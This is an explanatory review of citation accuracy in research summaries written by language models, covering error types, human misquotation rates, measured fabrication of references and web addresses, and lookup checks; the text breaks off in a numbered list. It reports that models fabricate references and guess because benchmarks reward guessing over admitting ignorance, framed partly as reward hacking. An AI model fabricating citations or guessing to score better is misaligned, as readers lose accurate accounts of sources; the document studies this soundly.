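# Citation accuracy in research summaries written with language models, and how errors spread

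## What a citation promises and how language models produce one

A citation links a statement to the work that supports it. Scholars also cite to direct readers to earlier work and to credit the people who did it. Citations matter most in a research synthesis, a text that combines and cites findings from several sources, such as a literature review or a report, because few of its readers go on to read those sources. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now search the literature and write a synthesis of several pages, with references, on request. They can also make up references that look just like real ones.

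A writer who cites a work promises the reader that the work exists, that the reference is good enough to find it, and that it contains what the writer claims it contains. The writer also promises to keep the source's figures and qualifications, including which people and period the figures cover and how certain they are.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has written much of this into its recommendations for authors and journals. *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* recommends that authors check each reference against the original or a database such as PubMed, and that they be able to attest that it supports the statement beside it. When authors report their own results, they should give the absolute numbers behind any percentage, so that later writers can include the denominator when they cite it. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*,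 humans remain responsible for whatever an AI tool helped them write, including full citations, and the committee does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

### The kinds of error

In an invented 2019 trial, Marsh and Oduya gave a new migraine drug to 200 adults for four weeks, and 60 of them (30%) reported side effects. A writer describing this trial can make several kinds of mistakes.

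| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic error | A mistake in the details of a reference (author, title, year, page, identifier) to a work that exists | The reference gives 2016 as the year of the trial. |
| Fabricated reference, or hallucinated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist | The writer credits the 30% to "Marsh and Feld, *Migraine Drugs in Daily Use*", which nobody wrote. |
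| Major quotation error | A statement that contradicts the cited source or has no basis in it | "Marsh and Oduya found no side effects." |
| Minor quotation error | A smaller slip that leaves the main claim standing | "30% of 200 patients with severe migraine reported side effects", when the trial admitted migraine of any severity. |
| Misattribution | A real finding or figure credited to the wrong source, experiment, group or measure | "30% of the 200 patients stopped taking the drug." |
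| Altered figure | A number whose value, unit, denominator, date or status (estimate or count) has changed | "Thirty patients reported side effects." |
| Secondary citation | Citing a work for a finding that it only repeats from an earlier one | The writer cites a 2022 review for the 30%, which the reviewers took from the trial. |

These kinds of error overlap. Writing "thirty patients" for 30% alters a figure, and it is also a quotation error because nothing in the trial report supports the new number. The term "quotation error" comes from medical research on citing and covers paraphrase as well as direct quotation. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) separate technical faults, such as a misspelled author name, from faults of content. They concede that researchers have no universally agreed definition of a major error, but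 they give two examples, both from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues, that make the difference between major and minor errors clear enough. In the major error, a writer stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In the minor one, a writer referred to "42 patients" where the original paper had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

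Finer divisions exist. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts misrepresentations into nine categories, with a tenth label for correct citations.

Secondary citation differs from the other errors because the claim may be accurate. Many researchers still count it as an error, and Baethge and Jergas give three reasons: readers who follow the reference do not reach the original report of the finding, the reviewer gets the credit that belongs to whoever produced the data, and second-hand reports are often wrong.

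Papers differ on when a bibliographic error becomes a fabricated reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real title listed with another real paper's authors as fabricated, because the reference then identifies a work that does not exist. It treats a wrong year or venue as an error in citing a real work. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that verify references, classifies invented identifiers and nonexistent venues as hallucinated, but also a real paper listed under the wrong venue and a preprint (a version released before journal publication) cited as published. A reference with the wrong journal name is therefore a clerical error under the first standard and a hallucination under the second, so a count of "fake citations" means little unless the report states which rule was used.

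Some references look wrong but are correct, because one paper can exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own year and venue. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, accept a reference to any of these versions. A reference that takes its year from one version and its journal from another is still an error.

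### From memory

Language models produce cited sentences in three main ways, and the likely errors among these depend on which one is used. The oldest method uses no documents. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until it is good at predicting the next piece of text, and those parameters store what it has absorbed about the literature. When asked for a reference, the model generates the surname, title, journal and year the same way it generates any other text, as a plausible continuation.

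A language model can often generate a correct reference for a famous paper, because the training text repeats that reference many times and the likely continuation is also the true one. References to a little-known trial appear much less often. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an earlier result by Niimi that the accuracy of generated references rises with the logarithm of how often other papers cite the work. When a reference is too rare in the training text for the model to reproduce it, the model can still follow the general pattern of references in that field, combining authors who do publish there with a plausible title.

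All three promises can fail when a model produces a citation this way. Fabricated references get the most attention, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that they are relatively easy to spot, because a reader who looks for the work finds nothing. It is worse for the reader when a model cites the real Marsh and Oduya trial but gives 20% for the side effects, because the reader has to open the paper to find the error.

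### From retrieved documents

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it doesn't have to answer from memory. For example, in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system to answer scientists' questions about those scientists' own papers. The system turns the question and every sentence of the papers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when meanings are similar. It picks the sentences closest to the question, adds key phrases from them to the question, and searches again until it has 60 sentences. Each sentence is labelled with its paper's title, its section and an identifier. The model then receives the question and the labelled sentences, with instructions to answer only from those sentences and to cite them.

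Retrieval can prevent fabricated references if a program copies each reference from the stored record, but retrieval is not enough by itself. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard retrieval has no citing mechanism, so developers have to add one. In the system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built, the model wrote the references itself, and it invented journal names, authors and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of published works) for papers whose text it had been given. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

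Other errors can occur even when the reference is sound. A system that retrieves single sentences may find the one with the 30% figure but miss the one, two paragraphs earlier, that limits it to four weeks. A model working from several papers can also attribute one paper's content to another. Martin-Boyle and colleagues saw their system describe a theme as common to "all three papers" when it had four, and the material appeared only in the fourth.

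Models given sources still draw on what they learned in training. When an expert asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem", but in the expert's field they stand for blade vortex interaction. When other questions went beyond the supplied papers, the model answered from its training, despite the instruction to admit gaps. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is small and now old, so its errors are weak evidence about current systems. Rao and Callison-Burch tested stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) with web search on, asking for the reference to a paper by title and author. They reasoned that if search made up for gaps in memory, the models would do equally well on famous and recent papers. The models did clearly worse on recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch read this as heavy reliance on memory, which is probably right in part.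 But they also saw accuracy fall between papers from 2025 and papers from 2026 for a model whose training data predated both, and attributed that drop to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest work. This design makes it hard to separate the effects of poor search from those of reliance on memory.

In some mistakes, the model substituted a different entry, so the author, title and venue were all wrong. In the rest, only one field was wrong.

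Wallat and colleagues describe a subtler way that a model's memory can affect its citations. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a system might retrieve one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model may answer from the first document and cite it, or it may answer from memory and then look for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalization. A post-rationalized citation to the first document would be correct, and a reader couldn't tell how the model had produced it. But the model might instead cite the second document merely because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be wrong. They therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A faithful citation refers to a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. Correctness is enough for a reader checking one finished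 sentence, but faithfulness matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the model's later sentences, because a model that cites by matching words will eventually cite a document that doesn't support its statement.

The order in which a system searches and writes affects how likely this is. Schreieder and colleagues distinguish systems that retrieve evidence before, during or after writing, and systems that use documents supplied by the user. A system that retrieves evidence after writing looks for sources that agree with a sentence it already has. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design.

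### Through a deep research system

A deep research system is one or more language models that search the web over many steps and write a long cited report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. The system finds pages, condenses them into extracts or summaries, turns those into notes with citations, and assembles the notes into a report. A separate model instance, or agent, usually does each job. Some products also have a separate agent for citations. Claude's Research feature has one alongside its search agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

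Every error of the retrieval route can occur at any step here, and the steps add errors of their own. In the invented trial, the page reports that 60 of 200 adults (30%) had side effects within four weeks. The summary keeps "30% of patients reported side effects", the notes have "about a third of patients get side effects", and the report ends up with "a third of users suffer side effects". Each version is a fairly reasonable rendering of the one before, but the last is a poor account of the trial. A model that writes the report from the notes alone cannot detect this. The citation is passed along separately, and it can drop out when two notes merge or end up on the neighbouring sentence. At each handover, the system needs to preserve provenance, the record of which source, table or experiment a statement or figure came from.

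### Support as a judgement

Here, a source supports a claim when a careful reader of the source would agree that it states the claim. Support therefore depends on a reader, unlike the source's existence, which is a matter of fact.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, formally defined this idea as "attributable to identified sources". The definition applies to a statement *s* that a reader can understand on its own once the date is known. "He was 25 years old" doesn't identify the person or the time, so the checker first has to rewrite it in full, as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The statement is attributable to *P*, the passages that the system offers as evidence, if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with "a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to *P*,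 *s*". For example, if *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, the statement passes even though *P* doesn't mention the age of 25, because the hearer can work it out.

By design, the test does not assess whether a claim is true. If Marsh and Oduya miscounted, a sentence that repeats their 30% is wrong but still attributable to them. Two common scores for cited text build on judgements of support. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany.

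The difficult parts of this definition are the generic hearer and the chosen level of confidence. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of the theatrical editions of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that the claim means the theatrical editions and not the longer ones. Careful readers will therefore disagree about whether the source supports the claim, because some will want the edition named.

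In a second case, from the medical literature, a writer states that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites several papers that take part in the debate. Strictly, the statement needs a source on the history of the debate, and none of the papers is one. Jergas and Baethge (2015) report in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* that they accepted such citations in an earlier study, because examples of the debate support what the writer meant. That reading seems sensible, but a stricter checker would record an error.

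These choices mostly affect judgments about minor errors. Baethge and Jergas found seven studies that reported how well their raters agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jergas and Baethge found one study that reported kappa separately for major and minor errors, and its value for minor errors was only 0.26. People can generally agree that a source does not mention Korsakoff's syndrome, but they agree much less about whether a paraphrase is too loose.

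Checkers also differ in how they treat small errors. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to answer yes or no, and to answer no if the wording misled, if important context was missing, or if even slight details had changed. Under this rule, a single unsupported detail fails the whole output. The medical researchers grade errors by severity, so they count De Lacey's "42 patients" as a minor error, whereas Rashkin's rule would fail it. Error rates from the two traditions cannot be compared until someone works out how many of the errors were minor.

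## The standard of comparison: how often human authors misquote their sources

Human authors often misquote their sources. In medical journals, where researchers have checked citations since the 1980s, about one citation in six is wrong in some way and about one in twelve is seriously wrong. A model's error rate should be compared with these figures, but the figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted errors.

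### How researchers check quotations

The method has changed little since De Lacey and colleagues published what was probably the first such study in 1985. Researchers choose a few journals, usually in their own specialty, and pick references at random from the articles. They find where the article cites each reference, read the source, and decide whether it supports the sentence. In the better studies, two people do this independently and settle their disagreements. The work is slow, so most samples contain only a few hundred citations.

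*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives examples of the citation errors that checkers find. In one major error, the citing authors wrote that their human subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but the study they cited was about rats whose kidney failure had persisted after their lead levels returned to normal. In one minor error, the citing authors wrote that vitamin A levels in the blood were not associated with later cancer, but the source had found this only for breast cancer.

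In 2025, Baethge and Jergas published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 46 studies into a weighted average. These studies had checked 32,074 quotations or references in 22 medical fields. Baethge and Jergas left out studies that follow the citations of a single paper, since researchers may pick such a paper because it had been misquoted.

They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors affect 8.0% of quotations, minor errors 7.8%, and secondary citations, which also count towards the total, 5.3%. These parts don't add up to the total because fewer studies reported them (36 for major and minor errors, and 18 for secondary citations).

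The rate has not improved over the last decade or since the 1980s. Language models can have written very few of the pooled citations, because the newest date from 2022. Baethge and Jergas report that in Baethge's earlier study of psychiatric articles, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and another 74% were of intermediate importance.

### Why the estimate fell from 25.4% to 16.9%

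Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge had pooled 28 studies and found a much higher total error rate of 25.4%, with 11.9% major and 11.5% minor errors. The rate has dropped since then because the method changed, not because citations became more accurate. When the two researchers recalculated the rate for the same 28 studies using the new method, they got 17.0%.

The main change was in the denominator. An article often cites the same work several times, for different statements. Many of the older studies counted wrong statements but divided by the number of references, which is smaller. Mogull pointed this out in 2017 after reviewing 15 studies that had found 804 errors in total. The error rate is 24.1% if those errors are divided by the 3,337 references the researchers had selected, but 14.5% if they are divided by the roughly 5,535 statements citing those references.

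In an invented example, a checker reads 100 statements in an article that cites 60 works, some more than once. She finds 8 major errors, 7 minor errors and 5 secondary citations.

| What she counts as an error | Divided by 100 statements | Divided by 60 references |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors only | 8% | 13% |
| Major and minor errors | 15% | 25% |
| Major errors, minor errors and secondary citations | 20% | 33% |

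Her 15 major and minor errors therefore give an error rate of either 15% or 25%, and both are calculated correctly. However, the 25% figure is not a true percentage, because several wrong statements can cite the same work.

Real studies differ by even more than this. Davids and colleagues checked 200 references in children's orthopaedics and found 136 major and minor errors, or 68 errors per 100 references. The articles cited those references 398 times, so Mogull puts the rate at 34.2%. Adding the 30 secondary citations to the errors and dividing by the number of references gives 83%, which matches the highest rate in the 2015 meta-analysis. Readers who see such figures second-hand may not learn how they were calculated. *How Are Citations Wrong?* repeats the 25.4%, and rates above 80%, without stating whether they are per reference or per citation.

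Secondary citations explain part of the remaining difference between the estimates. Jergas and Baethge's 25.4% falls to 21.5% without them. Mogull leaves them out of his 14.5% where the data allow and reports them separately, at 10.4% in the seven studies that recorded them. The 16.9% estimate includes them.

The corrected rates rely partly on estimates, because many of the older studies never reported how many statements they had covered. Mogull multiplied the number of references by 1.66 for ten of his 15 studies, and Baethge and Jergas used a factor of 1.56 for 22 of their 46. But some of the original checkers recorded at most one error per reference, however often the article cited it, and at least one team checked only the first mention. Dividing their errors by an estimate of all the mentions makes the rate too low, because nobody counted the errors in the other mentions.

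Mogull thinks his rate may be slightly too high, since several teams recorded the worst error they found for each reference. That would inflate a rate per reference, but it can't inflate a rate per statement, because each reference still contributes at most one error. Baethge and Jergas's own figures also suggest an underestimate. The studies with an estimated denominator average 12.7%, and the others average 21.5%. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the estimate gives about 20%, which closes most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas call their approach conservative, and the true average for these journals may well be above 17%.

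The last source of disagreement is how strictly checkers read. Calling the vitamin A error minor seems generous, since a finding about one cancer is very different from a finding about cancer in general. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which authors often cite evidence on opioid addiction without mentioning that it came from a specific hospital setting. One checker might call that a loose paraphrase and another a serious misrepresentation.

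Major errors give a somewhat steadier figure than the total. Mogull's counts work out at 9.4% of statements, against 8.0% in the 2025 meta-analysis.

### Other fields, and what the cited authors think

Studies outside medicine are fewer but find similar error rates. Jergas and Baethge describe an ecology study of 306 references in which 7.2% did not support the statement, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary citations. For general science, the abstract reprinted by Price (2020) in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* states that Smith and Cumberledge examined 250 random citations in high-impact journals. Grove's news report, *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’*, gives the result in its headline but puts the number of citations checked at 500.

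The largest study across disciplines is *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* by Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), published in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*. They showed researchers a real citation of their own article, together with the paragraph around it, and asked whether the citation was appropriate. They received 2,648 responses, and 16.6% of respondents disagreed. Wakeling and colleagues take this as their error rate.

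Respondents were also asked how far their article supported the statement. Of these, 62.4% chose "fully" and 29.5% "partially", while the other 8.1% said their article contradicted the statement or had nothing to do with it. The survey therefore yields an error rate of 8.1%, 16.6% or 37.6%, depending on which answers count as errors. Of the respondents who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still considered it appropriate.

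The 8.1% is very close to the medical figure for major errors, which is some reassurance that the medical figure is about right. However, four in five respondents worked in the health or life sciences, so the survey covers much of the same research. Only about 2% of the invited authors responded. Wakeling and colleagues attribute this mostly to spam filters, but authors with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. Rates ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 98 respondents from engineering and 156 from the social sciences and humanities, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

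The unit can also change when others report a result. Information for Practice's *'Lazy' authors?* (2025) reposts the opening of a *Science* news story, which says that one in six *papers* mischaracterizes a work it cites. The story is apparently about this survey, which found errors in one in six *citations*. An average social science article has 34 references, so at that rate nearly every paper would contain at least one error.

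### Why the studies disagree so much

The confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0% describes the uncertainty about the average. Baethge and Jergas also calculate a prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which they would expect the result of another similar study to fall. Sampling error accounts for very little of this spread. A single study of one journal is therefore a poor standard of comparison, whether its result is high or low.

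Wakeling and colleagues suspect that the spread reflects differences in checkers' standards more than differences in how well people cite. Their own three rates show that standards can have a large effect. But Mogull has evidence that journals differ too. He compares two similar studies of orthopaedic journals that took their samples only a year or two apart and found rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both studies, and their rates changed little: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British one. The gap between the studies probably came from the other journals in the samples.

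A journal's prestige is a weak guide to how accurately its articles cite their sources. Baethge and Jergas found that error rates fall slightly as a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles, rises. The correlation is –0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance, though they give 7.5%.

Total and major error rates are similar in surgical and non-surgical fields, but the minor error rate is 5.0% in surgical fields and 13.0% in non-surgical ones. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, the congress abstract by Baethge and Jergas, does not include this difference. Since major error rates are similar, surgeons may be more lenient when they grade minor errors.

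### What a fair comparison with models requires

A fair comparison needs the same unit and the same definition of an error for both human and machine. Statements are the better unit, because a long synthesis may cite one paper a dozen times. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, 15.9% of 4,649 citations to real works pointed to the "wrong paper", meaning that the source did not support the claim. The closer human figure is therefore the 8.0% for major errors, not the 16.9%. Another 46.7% of the models' citations supported the claim only in part, compared with 29.5% in the survey of cited authors.

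Even that comparison is rough, because a model judged the citations in *OpenBioRQ*, and a second model judge put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6%. The audit also covers only works that exist, and the human studies tend to drop references that the checkers can't trace. Leaving these out matters little when the authors are human, but it could make a model that invents references look more accurate than it is, so fabricated references need to be counted separately.

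The kind of text also matters, because a research synthesis resembles a review article, while most of the studies behind the 16.9% examined reports of original research. De Lacey and colleagues' early study included one journal that published mostly reviews. The study's overall error rate was 15% of 300 references, and Mogull gets 14.4% of 250 after removing that journal. That leaves about 9 errors in 50 references for the review journal, or 18%, but the sample is too small to show a difference.

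The survey of cited authors gives another reason to expect more errors in reviews, which contain a great deal of background. Respondents were less likely to approve of citations that provided background (68.9%) than of those for a fundamental idea (77.1%). Some suspected that the citing authors had read only the abstract or had copied the reference from another article.

Some studies come close to a direct comparison. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had three AI tools write syntheses of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Two experts, who did not know which tool wrote which text, gave the syntheses average accuracy marks of 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. They did not mark the published human review of the same articles, which served as the benchmark, so the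 experiment gives no human error rate.

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) had language models fill in citation sentences that people had originally written, so each human sentence has a machine counterpart about the same work. This design would suit a comparison of misquotation rates well, but the paper compares the writers' stance toward the cited work. Human authors supported the cited work in 21% of sentences and contrasted with it in 19%, while GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences 41% of the time. A model that turns criticism into endorsement may well be misquoting the source, but comparing stance alone cannot establish that.

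In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared answers from a literature-search system with 108 answers written by other experts. They also compared the human answers with those of GPT-4o working without retrieval, and preferred GPT-4o's in only 31% of cases. The study compares people and machines on the same task, but it measured which answers experts preferred, not how often the answers contained errors. The human texts were also answers to set questions rather than published reviews, and the models are now two years old.

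The most usable human figure is the 8% rate for major errors, at least until someone has the same checkers grade published and machine-written reviews without knowing which is which. At that rate, a hand check of 50 cited statements would find four with major errors.

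## Checking that a cited work exists

The 8% rate for major errors covers only citations to works that exist, but language models also cite works that don't. In experiments where models wrote references from memory, the share that were invented ranged from about a tenth to more than half. Models that search the web still cite some addresses where no page has ever existed. Readers can catch most of these false citations by looking them up. Programs now do this in bulk, though they also make some errors.

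### Why models invent references

References are easy to imitate because they all follow the same pattern. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently and how often they buy and how much they spend. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. That paper does not exist, although the journal is real, researchers called Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, and a real paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV".

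Models make the most citation errors with rarely cited works. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. Among the 81 that did, citation count correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the papers' details almost word for word. Niimi also found lower scores for papers below the median citation count, but that group may include the nonexistent papers, since they have no citations. The correlation is better evidence because it covers only real papers.

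*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar thresholds, with recall beginning at about 90 citations and nearly complete at about 1,200. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers, probably because they can't be predicted from a paper's subject. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether three models could identify a paper's authors. Their error rates were above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

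Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why rare facts cause errors even if the training text contains none. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate, based on a method of Alan Turing's, of how likely the next fact is to be one that the sample lacks. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, there are many more that the model has never seen, and it will produce plausible dates for those people too. For facts of this kind, with at least 99% probability,

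error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates per birthday, a billion examples and δ = 0, the model gets at least 19% wrong.

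This theory fits references only partly, because titles can be partly predicted from an author's field, while page numbers and DOIs are about as arbitrary as birthdays. The bound also describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. Later training could in principle prevent invented references, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors.

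Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from answering "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right. Web search reduces errors, but under the usual scoring a guess still earns more on average than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

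The latest guessing rates come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models on factual questions about many subjects. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the guessing rate is the share where it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates don't measure how often models invent references or how much they know. GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it doesn't know, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. Still, a model that has to name a paper it can't recall must also either guess or decline.

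### Fabrication rates in experiments

The later experiments build on an early one with ChatGPT. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews, on topics such as Brexit and the original purpose of Stonehenge, and tried to trace all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

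Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a review's topic affects how often its citations are fabricated. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders, and searched for the 176 references by hand. They concluded that 35 (20%) did not exist. The share was 6% for major depressive disorder, which has a very large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This agrees with the results on citation counts.

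They also asked whether a specialised topic leads to more fabrication than a general one, and the results conflict. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, compared with 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher rate, 32% compared with 24%. Each figure comes from a single text, so one bad review could explain either result.

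Of the 141 references to real works, 64 had at least one bibliographic error, most often in the DOI. The abstract wrongly gives 20 of 34 references for body dysmorphic disorder as fully accurate. The text gives 10 of 34, the only one of the two figures that fits the total of 77 fully accurate references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compares ten models from six developers. The models produced 69,557 references in four fields, and a program looked them up in three databases. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

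These rates are too high because they count some real works as hallucinated, although Naser describes them as conservative. The program scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest database record, and Naser counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. A language model with web search then checked samples of the references below 80. It found 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower. With a threshold of 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together falls from 41.7% to 17.4%.

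Some of the comparisons are more reliable. At either cut-off, OpenAI's small model improved from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's got worse. Structural engineering had a higher rate (50.1%) than natural language processing and AI (26.6%), whose literature is much easier to find online. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. Naser gives the rates as 74.1% and 55.0%, but both are above the overall 41.7%, so either this comparison omits many of the references or a figure is wrong. When not asked for references, the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses.

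Other instructions also affect how many references can be confirmed. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions without web search, using five prompts. Their program checked the resulting 17,443 references in the Crossref and Semantic Scholar databases. The table shows the share the program confirmed for the two stronger models.

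| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph with five references | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| The same, only from a given range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| A survey with eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% |
| Five references, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| All three conditions together | 10.6% | 0.5% |

Requiring papers from a range of years reduced citation accuracy the most. Every range ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they were unlikely to have seen often. They nearly always gave a year inside the range, so checking the format would have found nothing wrong.

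Only some of the unconfirmed references are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues sort them into "fabricated" and "unresolved", and the unresolved group is usually larger. Even so, their results for GPT-4o are far worse than the 20% that Linardon and colleagues found for the same model. A hand check of 100 references by Zhao and colleagues suggests that at most about half of GPT-4o's references under the plain prompt were real, counting every doubtful case as real. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions, which covered six broad areas of research in Zhao's study and three disorders in Linardon's. A model's fabrication rate on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

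### Invented web addresses

Search tools help, but models still cite some web addresses that have never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses that eight models with web search and two deep research systems cited in answers to 100 research queries.

A cited web page that won't open may once have existed. Suppose a report cites two pages about the migraine trial, and neither opens. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has a 2021 copy of the first, so that page existed and the reader can use the copy. The archive has no copy of the second. Rao and colleagues would call the first address stale and the second hallucinated.

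By this test, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode the highest. OpenAI's deep research system invented 3.5% of its addresses, and another 6.6% were stale. Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had invented addresses but no stale ones. A real search index usually contains some dead pages, so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote the addresses without taking them from search results.

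They also report that deep research systems invent addresses at a higher rate than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses in the deep research group, and the OpenAI system had a lower rate than the average for ordinary search. The result is a difference between two products and is weak evidence about deep research in general.

The true rates could be higher or lower than those Rao and colleagues report, although they call theirs lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that was never saved counts as invented if it later disappears. An invented address can also go uncounted if it happens to lead to a working page.

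They then gave three newer models the checking program as a tool, so the models could test their addresses and replace the bad ones before answering. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of addresses still failed after it used the tool, because it kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

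The final rates leave out addresses that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocks automated visitors or requires payment. These made up 10% to 20% of the addresses the models proposed. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open a sample of such addresses from an earlier run, 11% were dead. If the same is true here, the failure rates are one or two percentage points higher than reported, but the 83-line program still produced a large improvement.

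### Looking up a reference

Programs can more easily judge whether a cited work exists than whether it contains the claimed content. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that makes these two decisions separately. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about existence and 87.9% about content.

The published checkers differ in detail, but a sound procedure looks like this:

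1. Split the reference into authors, title, journal or other venue, year and identifier.
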